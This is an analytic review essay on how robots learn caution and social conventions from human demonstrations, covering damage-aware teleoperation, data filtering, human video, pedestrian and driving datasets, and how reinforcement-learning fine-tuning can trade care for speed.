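An older study, *Bimanual Telemanipulation with Force and Haptic Feedback and Predictive Limit Avoidance* (2021), found that force feedback didn't improve success at inserting a bar into a hole. Untrained operators succeeded in four of five attempts with it and in all five without it, and took about two minutes either way. The paper suggests that people easily compensate by sight. With five attempts each, the difference means little, and success rates don't measure how hard the operators pressed. The feedback helped most in picking objects up from the table, where the operator couldn't see the contact, so sight is probably a good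 substitute only when the contact is visible. *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that did find a benefit, in which success on contact-heavy tasks fell from 78% to 48% without force feedback.

### Operators who could see the damage

Many demonstrations come from simulators, where nothing normally breaks and an operator has little reason to be careful. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added breakage. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it through excessive force, extreme temperature or contact with liquid. For force, the loss at each moment is

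$$d=\Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-\mathcal{E},\;0)$$

Here $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and $F_{\perp}$ is the rest, as in a steady squeeze. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ combine them into a single load. $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest load the object can take unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast its health falls above that load. In the paper's settings, a wine glass is unharmed at a load of 15 and loses all its health at 16, while a box of crackers can take 200.

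Operators teleoperated a simulated robot through five tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects, picking up an egg, adding wood to a lit fireplace, pouring water near a laptop, and wiping a counter. In half of the demonstrations, they saw a live health bar for each object, and damaged objects could also turn red. The bars included objects outside the camera's view, such as a wine bottle that had fallen behind the furniture. In the other half, operators saw only the ordinary video. The paper's task-by-task list gives 45 demonstrations of each kind for the shelf and egg tasks and 30 of each kind for the other three, or 360 in all, but elsewhere the paper gives totals of 90 and 450. It doesn't report the number of operators.

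Balaji and colleagues say that the live feedback made the demonstrations significantly safer, but they publish no damage scores for the demonstrations. Their evidence comes from the policies they trained, which they tested 30 times per task. They counted a success as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped the counter every time, but safely in only 35% of attempts. Across the five tasks, policies completed substantially more attempts safely when they were trained only on demonstrations with live feedback, or on the mixed data with every episode removed in which an object's health fell below 95. On the shelf task, the policy trained on the filtered data more often put the box on the side without fragile objects.

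The researchers then tested two of the tasks on a real arm, with ten trials of each. The policy trained without feedback completed 70% of the trials, but only 5% of all trials were completed safely, and it did something unsafe in 75%. The policy trained on filtered episodes completed 75% of the trials, with 65% of all trials completed safely, and did something unsafe in 15%. This large difference came from changing only the data, but filtering may not explain all of it, because the filtered set also included recordings made with the health bars.

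The operators could evidently be more careful than they were with the ordinary interface. A health bar shows operators what they have damaged and also reminds them that damage counts, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A written instruction to avoid damage would be a useful third condition.

Damage scores are also useful when a robot learns without imitation. Balaji and colleagues trained a robot from scratch with a reward for bringing a plate closer to its place on a counter, and it learned to drop the plate. With a penalty for damage, it put the plate down gently.

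### Keeping successes and cutting pauses

Few datasets include damage scores, and developers usually filter by success instead. For example, *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses a cleaned version of DROID with 74,604 episodes, all marked successful.

This filter removes the breakages but keeps most of the abrupt handling that makes them more likely. Suppose operators put 80 glasses on a shelf gently and break one, and put 20 there abruptly and break four. The filter leaves 79 gentle recordings and 16 abrupt ones. The abrupt share falls only from 20% to 17%, so a robot that imitates the data will be abrupt almost as often as before. The recordings also no longer show that abrupt placement breaks more glasses. A value function trained on them would rate the abrupt style higher, because it takes fewer steps.

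A stricter definition of success helps. *RoboPaint* accepts a demonstration only if nobody dropped the object or started over, and Tan and colleagues counted a key insertion only if the key showed no visible damage. Developers can also add some of the missing recoveries. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, describe the winning entry in a simulated manipulation contest. They trained only on successes, but some of these began where a policy had gone wrong, such as just after the gripper had closed on nothing, and so showed how to recover.

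Cutting pauses is also routine. The filter in *MolmoAct2* keeps only stretches of continuous activity that last at least a second. *SCAP* (2026) deletes a step from the training data if every joint turned by less than 0.0001 radians (about 0.006 degrees) and the gripper's width changed by less than a tenth of a millimeter. This rule applies throughout the recording, even around a grasp, so it would delete a half-second pause to check the grip before lifting.

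Developers remove pauses from demonstrations because pauses can teach a policy to stall. A person ends a pause when she is satisfied, but the camera images may look the same throughout, so the policy has no cue to start moving again. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that robots often get stuck making tiny repeated movements at points that need precision. These stalls accounted for 84.9% of the failures of one policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations. Filtering out the small movements and making the robot carry out longer sequences of movements between observations avoided the stalls but could make overall performance worse, apparently because some of the small movements were useful.

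Some pauses in demonstrations aren't worth keeping. Zheng and colleagues shortened the hesitation in their bottle-grasping demonstrations and had the lift begin gradually while the gripper was still closing. Together with other changes to the data, this raised success at grasping the cap from 89% to 98%. However, many of their demonstrations came from scripted programs, whose pauses involved no human judgment. Someone cleaning recordings of people can't assume the same about the pauses in them.

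### What the camera misses

People filmed working with their own hands don't have to use the clumsy interface, so they move at normal speed and can feel what they are holding. But the video doesn't record forces. Yang and colleagues say that every scalable source of human demonstrations leaves them out.

Video doesn't record weight or heat either. A cook might pick up one pan with her bare hand but reach for a cloth before touching another that looks the same, because she felt warmth as her hand came near. A policy trained on the video couldn't tell the pans apart, just as it couldn't tell a full mug from an empty one. Intentions are also hard to see. If the cook stops with a glass above the shelf, she may be checking that there is room, listening to someone, or thinking of another shelf.

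Extra sensors can fill some of these gaps. *DexViTac* (2026) describes a system that records touch along with video and hand motion. Demonstrations took 14.5 seconds on average, compared with 13.1 seconds for bare hands, so the added sensing slowed people by only about 11%. (Teleoperation took 112.3 seconds per demonstration by one of its figures and about 43 by another, and is far slower by either.)

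Demonstrations can capture a person's caution, though, only if the person feels the force and the system records it, and some devices provide only one of these. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FOMI*, built a handheld gripper that works like a pair of scissors. The hand feels roughly half to two-thirds of the force at the tips, and on four contact-heavy tasks people collected demonstrations about 29% more efficiently than with the best alternative. But the recordings contain only images and the gripper's position and opening, so a robot trained on them gets data showing that someone stopped squeezing, but not the force she felt that made her stop. Shen and colleagues also discuss UMI-FT, a handheld gripper that records contact forces but has a trigger mechanism that lets the operator feel little of them.

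Another approach is to calculate the forces afterward. Yang and colleagues filmed people's hands with 22 infrared cameras and had a simulated hand repeat each movement. A policy corrected the hand until the object followed its recorded path, and the simulator supplied the contact forces. The corrections raised the success rate on single-hand recordings from 7.3% to 59.3%, and using the calculated forces improved later robot policies by 11.8 percentage points. These forces reproduce the object's motion but may differ from the forces the person used. A light grip and a very tight one can move a glass along the same path, and the policy was rewarded for following the path and making the right contacts, not for being gentle.

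### Staged and everyday video

Much of the human video in robot training is staged. *Phantom* (2025) notes that curated videos simplify learning because they explicitly show the behavior the task needs. Such videos usually show a single task done at a clear table without interruption. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human video researchers combine with robot data consists largely of demonstrations in which people deliberately move like a robot. Someone who handles a glass as if her hand were a gripper won't put her little finger under the base, so the recording leaves out some of the care she ordinarily takes.

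Li and colleagues studied what everyday video can contribute, using 532 cooking videos from the Ego-Exo4D dataset, in which a head-mounted camera and four or five others film people cooking naturally. The extra views let them locate the right hand accurately, which gave 28 hours of usable data. They trained policies on this data together with robot demonstrations of six tasks, including stacking, pouring and picking up objects, and tested the policies with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

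| Robot demonstrations per task | Success with robot data alone | Success with everyday video added |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

When robot data was scarce, these 28 hours also helped more than EgoDex's 145 hours of laboratory video, which led to 19.4% success. Li and colleagues think the variety of scenes mattered more than the number of hours. The quality of the hand tracking also mattered. Success was 24.7% when software estimated the hand's position from the head-mounted camera alone, so ordinary internet video would currently help less.

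The gain also depended on giving the network separate components for human and robot actions. With shared components, the success rate was only 17.5%. People cooking naturally often do something different from what the robot should do in a similar-looking scene, and shared components have to fit both behaviors.

Some of the benefit seems to come from people's motions. On five of the tasks, the policy trained without human video always failed by only a few centimeters, and adding the video corrected many of these errors. Li and colleagues examined this only in settings where the video had clearly helped. For pouring, the most complex of the six tasks, they could not tell whether motion had transferred. They measured only success, so it is unknown whether the robot poured or gripped more carefully. The separate components may even make such care less likely, since they let the robot's own demonstrations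 determine how it moves. Everyday video probably contains more natural caution than staged video, but it is harder to transfer.

### Other people in the recordings

A robot can't learn from recordings how to behave around a child if no child appears in them. *EgoLive* (2026) describes one of the more promising datasets in this respect, with 1,680 hours of video from recruited workers doing real jobs in places such as homes, shops and pharmacies. It reports counts of tasks, objects, object attributes and actions, but not how often bystanders, children or animals appear. Its comparison of nine egocentric datasets covers features such as length, resolution and hand tracking, but has no entry for other people.

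Li and colleagues mention that other people are often near the wearer in Ego-Exo4D, but give no figure. To avoid tracking the wrong person's hands, they used a hand position only if the head-mounted camera also had a valid view of the hand. That makes sense for learning to cook, but it means the training actions come only from the wearer and everyone else is treated as background.

The recordings could contain very few moments involving other people or animals. If a toddler reached toward the work surface once in every 500 hours of filming, EgoLive would contain about three such moments among its 65,866 episodes. There may be fewer, since recruited workers probably prefer to film when no toddler is around. The developers already run software that finds hands and objects in every video, so counting people and animals too would take little extra work.

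## What robots learn about people: distance, handovers and right of way

Other people rarely appear in recordings of household tasks, but they are in almost every scene when a robot or car crosses a public place. Researchers have recorded many such journeys so that machines can learn how to behave around pedestrians and drivers. Much of this behavior, unlike careful handling of a glass, depends on what others do. Keeping to the right, for example, only works if the people coming the other way do the same.

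### Walking among pedestrians

*Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes 8.7 hours of teleoperation on a university campus in Austin, Texas. Four people, two of them co-authors, used a joystick to steer a wheeled robot and a four-legged one through crowds. The researchers trained a policy on the legged robot's recordings by behavior cloning and tested it with 14 people. In one test a person stood in the robot's path, and in the other the person and the robot started ten meters apart and swapped places.

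On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the cloned policy 4.39 for being considerate and 4.71 for how safe it felt. A standard route planner, which wasn't designed to be considerate, got 2.86 and 2.89. The study doesn't report which side the robot passed on or how much room it left, so it's hard to tell what people liked. In the second test, participants had also been told to walk considerately, so they may have done some of the avoiding themselves.

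The recordings give a better hint about which side the policy passes people on. On journeys that the policy had not trained on, Karnan and colleagues measured the largest gap between its predicted path and the operator's. This gap averaged 0.26 (presumably meters) for the policy and 1.25 for the planner. A path on the wrong side of a pedestrian would usually be more than 0.26 meters from the operator's, so the policy probably copied the operators' choice of side fairly often. But the average also includes stretches where nobody was in the way.

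In *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) recorded people walking without a robot. Thirteen people wore a helmet with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones while they walked about 100 kilometers in and around Washington, D.C. They often repeated a route in a casual, a neutral and a rushed manner, because hurrying may change a person's speed and distance from others. The resulting dataset, MuSoHu, contains 300 walks and about 20 hours of recordings. A policy trained to imitate ten of the walks avoided collisions on two robots, but this doesn't show that it learned to behave politely around people. Nguyen and colleagues also note that people signal where they are going with their gaze and posture, so a robot that copies only a walker's late sidestep omits the glance that warned the other person.

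A policy can learn some courteous behavior from teleoperation. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes a robot yielding to a pedestrian in front of it, though only in a single scene. Engineers can also set the distance a robot keeps from people. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) trains a robot in simulation with a comfort threshold of 0.5 meters. That number is easy to read and change, but half a meter may be more space than people expect in a packed corridor and too little on an empty path.

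In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) chose not to score distance, because a person can walk close beside a robot without anything being wrong. That is a fair objection to a simple distance score, but they measured only success, collisions and time, so a robot that passed everyone ten centimeters away could score very well.

They collected 11 hours of data on a crowded campus. In 24 real trials with four to six people each, plain behavior cloning succeeded 38% of the time and their improved version 79%. Collisions per meter fell from 0.06 to 0.01. A policy built with Karnan and colleagues' method succeeded only 25% of the time and often drove straight into people, so the method's high ratings in encounters with one person are weak evidence of how it performs in crowds.

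One of the three changes that helped most was to mirror every recording, so that each pass on the left also became a pass on the right. This doubles the data but erases the convention of passing on a particular side. If the operator met people head-on 100 times and passed on the right in 90 of them, the mirrored data has 100 passes on each side. The policy still learns to go around people, but it can't learn which side they expect it to take. Han and colleagues' tests were unlikely to reveal this, because they counted collisions and the simulated pedestrians followed a collision-avoidance formula instead of local custom.

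### Why reward alone can't pick a side

Reinforcement learning would not bring the convention back. Suppose that a robot and a pedestrian meet in a corridor. The robot earns 1 point if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and loses 1 point if they block each other. If a share $p$ of the people it meets keep right, its expected rewards are

$$U(\text{right})=p-(1-p)=2p-1,\qquad U(\text{left})=1-2p$$

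Keeping right is better when $p$ is above one half, and keeping left when it is below. Everyone keeping right and everyone keeping left are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. Both earn 1 point per meeting, so the reward doesn't show which one the town uses.

In self-play, a policy practices with copies of itself, so $p$ depends only on what the copies do. They may start out evenly split, drift slightly left by chance, and then all learn to keep left because most of the others do. Any of them would then block pedestrians in a town where people keep right, even though the copies never block one another.

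Human data supplies the missing fact, and a small amount can be enough. If developers add a bonus $b$ for keeping right as people do, keeping right becomes better once

$$p>\tfrac12-\tfrac{b}{4}$$

With a bonus of 0.1, the threshold is 47.5%, so copies that start evenly split all end up on the right. If 90% of them already kept left, the bonus would have to be more than 1.6 to move them to the right. Using the human data at the beginning of training therefore requires the smallest bonus.

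### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested this idea on simulated cars. They used traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and rewarded each car for reaching its destination. Some policies learned through self-play with this reward alone. Others also received a small penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. The researchers then put one trained car at a time into new scenes where all the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

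| Policy | Reached destination | Collided with a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from human data | 43.95% | 14.40% |
| Self-play alone | 67.40% | 27.30% |
| Self-play with human data | 76.30% | 14.65% |

When the self-play policies drove among copies of themselves, the collision rates were much closer, at 8.94% without human data and 6.40% with it. Most of the difference appeared only when they drove in recorded human traffic.

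Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated this with far more practice, about 63 years of simulated driving. They also subtracted a point for a collision or for leaving the road. In recorded traffic, the policy without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data and 0.8% with 30 hours. A pure imitation policy trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

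The improvement is smaller when collisions that the policy did not cause are included. The total collision rate fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, so the rate of collisions caused by others rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, probably because replayed cars can't brake and therefore hit a car that waits. The policy with human data also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

The policy with human data did drive more considerately. Cornelisse and colleagues report that it followed other cars at a greater distance, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. It took 6.4 seconds to finish an average scene, compared with 3.8 for the policy without human data. The collisions it caused were also milder. The car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of them, down from 23.3% without human data.

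The cars seem to have learned patience from the human data more than which side of the road to drive on. Cars trained without it were an average of 13.3 meters from the recorded human position along the road but only 2.4 meters sideways. Every simulated car started where a real car had been and headed for where that car ended up, so even "self-play without human data" relied on human driving to put cars on the proper side.

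Patience is also harder to teach than which side of the road to use. The reward is the same on the left and the right, but discounting makes arriving early worth more, so the human data had to counteract the reward rather than just select between equally rewarded options.

Engineers can instead write human manners into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system that learned cautious, natural-looking driving through self-play, without demonstrations. Its developers had to tune nine reward terms individually and deliberately vary the simulation. This takes much more work than collecting half an hour of driving, but people can inspect the reward terms. Cornelisse and colleagues tested their own policies only in simulation, and they caution that it is still an open question how well the results would carry over to real roads.

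### Handing someone a pair of scissors

People who pass scissors politely hold the closed blades so that the other person can take the handles. A robot that learned to pick up scissors from videos of people cutting paper would instead hold the handles and offer the points. It would need recordings of handovers to learn the custom, and a gripper that can hold the blades securely to follow it.

Handing someone scissors handle first lowers the risk of a cut, whereas keeping right is an arbitrary convention. A robot could therefore learn to offer the handle from a reward that penalized injuries. But a reward for getting the scissors into the other person's hand is the same whichever end the robot offers. A video's last frame may not show the difference either, because it can look the same once the receiver has turned the scissors around. The study by Guan and colleagues includes a points-first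 handover among its examples of behavior that completes a task but that people object to.

Robots don't necessarily learn such safeguards from good examples. In HazardArena, a policy trained only on safe tasks handed dangerous objects to a mannequin almost as readily as safe ones, although those tests did not examine which end it offered. A direct test would have a robot pass people knives and screwdrivers that were not in its recordings, and count how often it offers the handle first. Spoons would be a useful comparison, because a robot that had only learned a habit might turn every handle toward the receiver, while one that had learned the reason would be stricter about knives.

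### Generosity in a cooking game

Unlike passing sides and grips, how much people value helping others isn't visible. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to infer it using inverse reinforcement learning. They had 300 American adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, play an online game about making onion soup. The player's onions were close to the stove, while a second cook had to walk further. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time and so reduced the player's points. The players didn't know that the other cook was a computer program.

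In the first one-minute round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. Some of the difference may not be cultural, because women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues mention that gender also influenced behavior. Recent experience also affected sharing. Players who received help from the program in the second round shared about twice as much in the third, while players who received none hardly changed. Nobody's pay depended on the score, so sharing didn't reduce anyone's earnings.

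The researchers then fitted a separate reward function to each group's first round. The function takes 18 numbers that describe the game, such as where the player stands and whether the other cook has an onion. The researchers started with a guess at the reward and trained an agent on it. They then compared how often the agent and the people were in each situation, adjusted the reward to bring the two closer, and repeated the process. On a scale where onions in the player's own pot are worth 1, the fitted reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

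The difference carried over to six rearranged kitchens without further training. In each, the Latino group's reward function assigned sharing a higher value relative to cooking than the White group's did. Oliveira and colleagues also tried an unrelated problem, in which an agent with a regular income decides at every step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often.

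This second result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers replaced "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" by hand and kept the values 0.27 and 0.08, so the agent with the higher value was expected to donate more. No people played the donation game, so it is unknown whether the two groups would differ there in the same way. A value inferred from one setting may not describe the same people in another. As a reason for doubt, Oliveira and colleagues cite Maasai men, who behaved differently in a standard trust game when the experimenter framed it as a local gift-giving tradition.

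### Whose habits the robot learns

The people in these recordings come from very few places. Karnan and colleagues warn that their Austin data may contain regional habits, such as staying on the right and overtaking on the left. The data may also reflect each operator's personal style. A network could identify which of two operators was driving from ten seconds of data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that there is more than one considerate way to drive a robot. That is plausible, but the network also received the joystick commands and may have recognized how each person handled the stick.

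Both driving studies took their demonstrations only from the car that recorded each scene, because its path is measured most accurately. That car belonged to Waymo's self-driving program. If a trained test driver or Waymo's software was driving, the policies learned how to behave around other road users from an atypical driver.

Nguyen and colleagues hope that researchers in other countries will copy their helmet, and they note that pedestrians in some cultures don't mind walking very close together, while those in others keep apart. More varied recordings would help a robot learn to open unfamiliar doors, but they can make it worse at following local conventions. Suppose that 60% of the recordings come from places where people keep right and 40% from places where they keep left, and that the robot can't tell where it is. A perfect imitator would pass on the right 60% of the time, so it would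 be wrong in 40% of meetings where people keep right and 60% where they keep left. Similarly, a robot that kept an average distance would be too far away for one culture and too close for another.

Developers therefore need to either record where each demonstration comes from and tell the robot where it is working, or add some local data at the end of training. The driving results suggest that half an hour of local data might be enough, at least for a policy that also gets years of simulated practice.

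### Encounters that nobody demonstrates

Recordings of a child running in front of a robot will be scarce, because no responsible researcher would stage one and a good operator who sees a child near the path slows down long before there is an emergency. Such recordings show the robot slowing down early, which is worth imitating, but not what to do when it slows down too late. Han and colleagues count it as an advantage of imitation that experts can demonstrate without collisions, but this also means the robot gets few examples of the last half-second before one.

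Even ordinary difficult moments are rare in the data. In 73% of Han and colleagues' demonstrations, the robot was simply following its planned path. SCAND's 138 recordings include only six labels for blind corners and six for crossing a line of waiting people. *MUSON* (2025), a dataset derived from MuSoHu, deliberately keeps rare behaviors that matter for safety, but it is limited to those the walkers happened to record.

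Simulation fills part of this gap, because cars can crash there without hurting anyone. Self-play starts with nearly random driving, and Cornelisse and colleagues think the wide range of situations this produces is one reason their policies are more robust than those learned by imitation. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* describes a similar method, in which simulated pedestrians ignore the robot during training so that it has to learn to dodge them.

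Even after practice, Cornelisse and colleagues' policies with human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time on 200 especially difficult scenes, up from 0.7%. Thirty minutes of ordinary driving contains few such scenes, if any, so the car's behavior in them depends mostly on what it learned from the reward.

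## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes a policy learned from people

The simulated cars learned most of their driving from a reward and some of their habits from half an hour of human data. Robots that handle objects usually learn in the opposite order. They first imitate people, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them faster and more reliable. Whether the robots stay as cautious as the demonstrators depends on what the reward measures.

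### One round of training in π*0.6

In RECAP, the training method behind Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, Amin and colleagues penalize the robot for every time step and for failure. They mark each action as positive or negative by comparing the robot's progress with the value function's prediction. During pretraining, they compare the time the person still needed at each moment of a human demonstration with the time the value function predicted, and they mark about 30% of the data as positive. Among successful demonstrations of a task, the quicker ones get the positive marks, so before the robot has practiced anything, the policy learns to associate the positive mark with people's faster work.

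To specialize the policy in a task such as making espresso, Amin and colleagues first train it on demonstrations of that task with every action marked positive. At this point it copies quick and slow operators alike. The robot then practices while people label the outcomes, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues retrain the value function on all the data for the task, update the marks, and retrain the policy. They start each round from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy because they found this helped avoid drift.

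In these rounds, an action's mark depends on the 50 steps that follow it, or one second at the robot's control rate. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's practice data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they reduced this share to about 10% to speed up the robot, because training on good human demonstrations had produced policies that succeeded often but worked slowly.

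### How the marks treat a pause

Say that a robot is carrying a glass and the value function predicts 500 more steps. The robot stops for 25 steps to check its grip, finds nothing wrong, and then carries on at the expected pace for another 25. It has paid 50 points and is only 25 steps closer to the end, so the advantage is

$$A=-50+(-475)-(-500)=-25$$

An approach at half the expected speed for the same 50 steps gets the same score. The method counts a pause or slow approach as a loss if it made no difference to the outcome.

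The marks can discourage a pause that raises the average reward. Suppose that the check prevents a failure in one attempt out of 100, and that a failure lowers the reward by 10,000 points, the number of steps in a 200-second attempt. The check then prevents an average loss of 100 points per attempt and loses 25 itself, for a net gain of 75. But each mark comes from a single attempt and shows only whether the advantage exceeded the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the check gets a negative mark in the 99 attempts where nothing was wrong and a positive mark in the one where it prevented a failure.

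Skipping the check would rarely get a bad mark. If the glass slips three seconds later, the moment when the robot could have checked is already outside the one-second window. The value function could still register the danger, but only if the loose grip shows in the camera images or the gripper's position. A policy trained on these marks would probably learn to stop checking. (This follows from how Amin and colleagues compute the marks. They did not test it.)

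*DexPIE* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reward to a robot hand with fingers and sets the failure penalty to the length of the longest attempt. It replaces the yes-or-no mark with a graded score, which distinguishes a slightly slow action from a disastrous one. Across three real tasks, the method improved success by 37.3% over a policy trained on demonstrations. The graded score should penalize an uneventful pause somewhat less. But it levels off at high advantages, so it can't give full weight to the rare cases where an action prevents a failure.

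The reward still encourages care. In the espresso task, an attempt fails if the robot drops the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) or spills the coffee, so training strongly discourages both. Human labelers also judge several aspects of quality, which the developers combine into one success label.

### What π*0.6 gained

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making a double espresso, and assembling cardboard boxes. They mainly measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. After practice, throughput more than doubled on espresso and on the harder laundry task, which involves many kinds of clothing, and failures fell by about half. The success rate was above 90% on every task except the harder laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

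Fewer failures explain only part of the gain in throughput. If failures fall from 20% to 10%, the success rate rises only from 80% to 90%, so doubling the throughput also requires attempts to be about 1.8 times as fast. Even if failures fall from 40% to 20%, attempts must be 1.5 times as fast. The gain in speed is clearer with T-shirts and shorts, where the first round of practice brought success above 90% and the second mainly increased throughput. Throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds.

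To count as a success, the robot must also make an espresso within 200 seconds or assemble a box within 600. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. A robot that makes a perfect espresso in 210 seconds is penalized both for the extra steps and for failing.

Working faster makes sense in a factory, and much of the slowness in teleoperated demonstrations comes from the interface anyway. Amin and colleagues say they want robots to exceed the speed of human teleoperation. But neither throughput nor success rate measures where the robot saved time, whether in free movement through the air or in the last few centimeters before contact.

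### Strong guidance and aggressive motion

The developers can strengthen the effect of the positive mark at run time with a setting called guidance, written $\beta$. In simplified form, the resulting policy is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\;P(\text{positive}\mid o,a)^{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of human behavior and earlier robot policies that produced the data. Suppose it sets a glass down gently 60% of the time and briskly 40%. If 20% of the gentle placements and 70% of the brisk ones are marked positive, then 40% of all placements are, as in the developers' usual setting.

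| Guidance strength | Gentle placements | Brisk placements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (copy the data) | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 11% | 89% |

Amin and colleagues warn that high strength settings can push the policy's actions to the edges of what it has learned, which "can lead to overly aggressive motions", but they give no measurements of speed or force. They rely mainly on the threshold instead, using a strength of 1 by default and settings such as 1.5 to 2.5 where useful.

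It also shows that part of the support argument still holds after fine-tuning. If neither people nor earlier robot policies ever took an action, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it a probability of zero, and multiplying by the second factor leaves it at zero. A perfectly trained policy would still never throw the glass. But the argument applies only to actions that never occur in the data. If one hurried operator in 50 banged glasses onto the shelf, fine-tuning could make that the policy's usual way of placing them.

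### Using demonstrations without copying them

Some methods keep even less of the demonstrators' style. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that learned tasks such as assembling parts of a computer, flipping an object in a pan, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. For each task, people usually recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and trained a classifier to recognize success from images. The robot then practiced for one to two and a half hours, and a person took over when it needed correcting.

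Luo and colleagues' robot succeeded about twice as often on average as imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data, and it worked 1.8 times as fast. They call its speed on most of the tasks superhuman.

Half of each training batch came from the demonstrations. The policy update favors actions with a high predicted reward, plus some randomness to encourage exploration, but has no term for resembling the demonstrations. They therefore served as examples of what leads to success, and the update did not reward a person's slow approach unless it helped.

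The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, regardless of how long the task took, but discounting made faster success worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37, while success after 56 steps, about 1.8 times as fast, is worth 0.57.

On tasks with contact, Luo and colleagues used a separate low-level controller to limit the commands that reached the arm, so that the robot could try random actions safely during practice. Engineers designed the controller, and it worked regardless of how the demonstrators moved.

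Human video can also help a robot improve after it has started acting for itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, used such video to pretrain a policy, along with a model that predicts what an action will do and a value model that estimates how close a scene is to success. After a recoverable failure, the system proposes several corrective actions, predicts the result of each, and adds the action with the highest predicted value to the training data, so nobody has to demonstrate the correction.

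Average success rose from 40% to 81% on seven real tasks, on both a mobile robot and a stationary arm. On a set of five tasks, adding these corrections to another pretrained policy raised success by 25.3 points, while a version of RECAP without human corrections raised it by only 5.3. This is some of the best evidence that watching people can help a robot recover from its own mistakes, a weakness of plain imitation. But the system ranks corrections by how close they bring the scene to success, which does not appear to favor the gentler of two equally effective ones. The researchers report success rates but no measure of care.

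### Caution traded for speed

When a fine-tuned robot handles things more roughly than its demonstrators did, one possible cause is that it earns more reward by moving quickly, even though it can still move gently. In the documented case of the T-shirt policies, developers used fine-tuning to speed up behavior that was successful but slow. This case doesn't show that fine-tuning made the robot less careful, because nobody measured a loss of caution, and folding a shirt quickly rarely damages it.

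No published experiment seems to show a robot arm becoming less careful as fine-tuning made it faster. The driving experiments come closest, but the policies that drove faster and collided more often had never been trained to imitate people, so the experiments don't show a loss of caution learned from people.

Human corrections could restore some of the missing care. Amin and colleagues mark every correction as positive, even a slow one, such as when an operator takes over and lowers a glass slowly. But corrections are hard to give in time once the robot works about as fast as an expert, so they used none for T-shirts and shorts. They also note that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't correct the robot with consistent quality.

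### Forgetting what practice doesn't use

A robot can also lose a behavior that fine-tuning never requires, even if the reward doesn't penalize it. Training adjusts parameters that many skills share, and if those changes damage a skill that never affects the reward, nothing corrects the damage.

The best-known example among agents trained on human video is VPT (Video PreTraining), a Minecraft agent that OpenAI introduced in 2022. VPT learned to play by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video, for which another model had inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long series of steps.

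The videos included players smelting iron in furnaces, but an agent that hasn't found any iron gets no reward for knowing how to smelt it. The researchers warned that fine-tuning could erase such skills before they became useful. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy, and training made less progress without it.

A robot could lose household safety habits in the same way. While it practices making espresso at a single counter, it never has to keep a glass away from a shelf's edge or stop for a child. No case of a fine-tuned robot forgetting such a habit appears to have been documented, but developers could easily miss the loss if they test the robot only on the task it was fine-tuned for.

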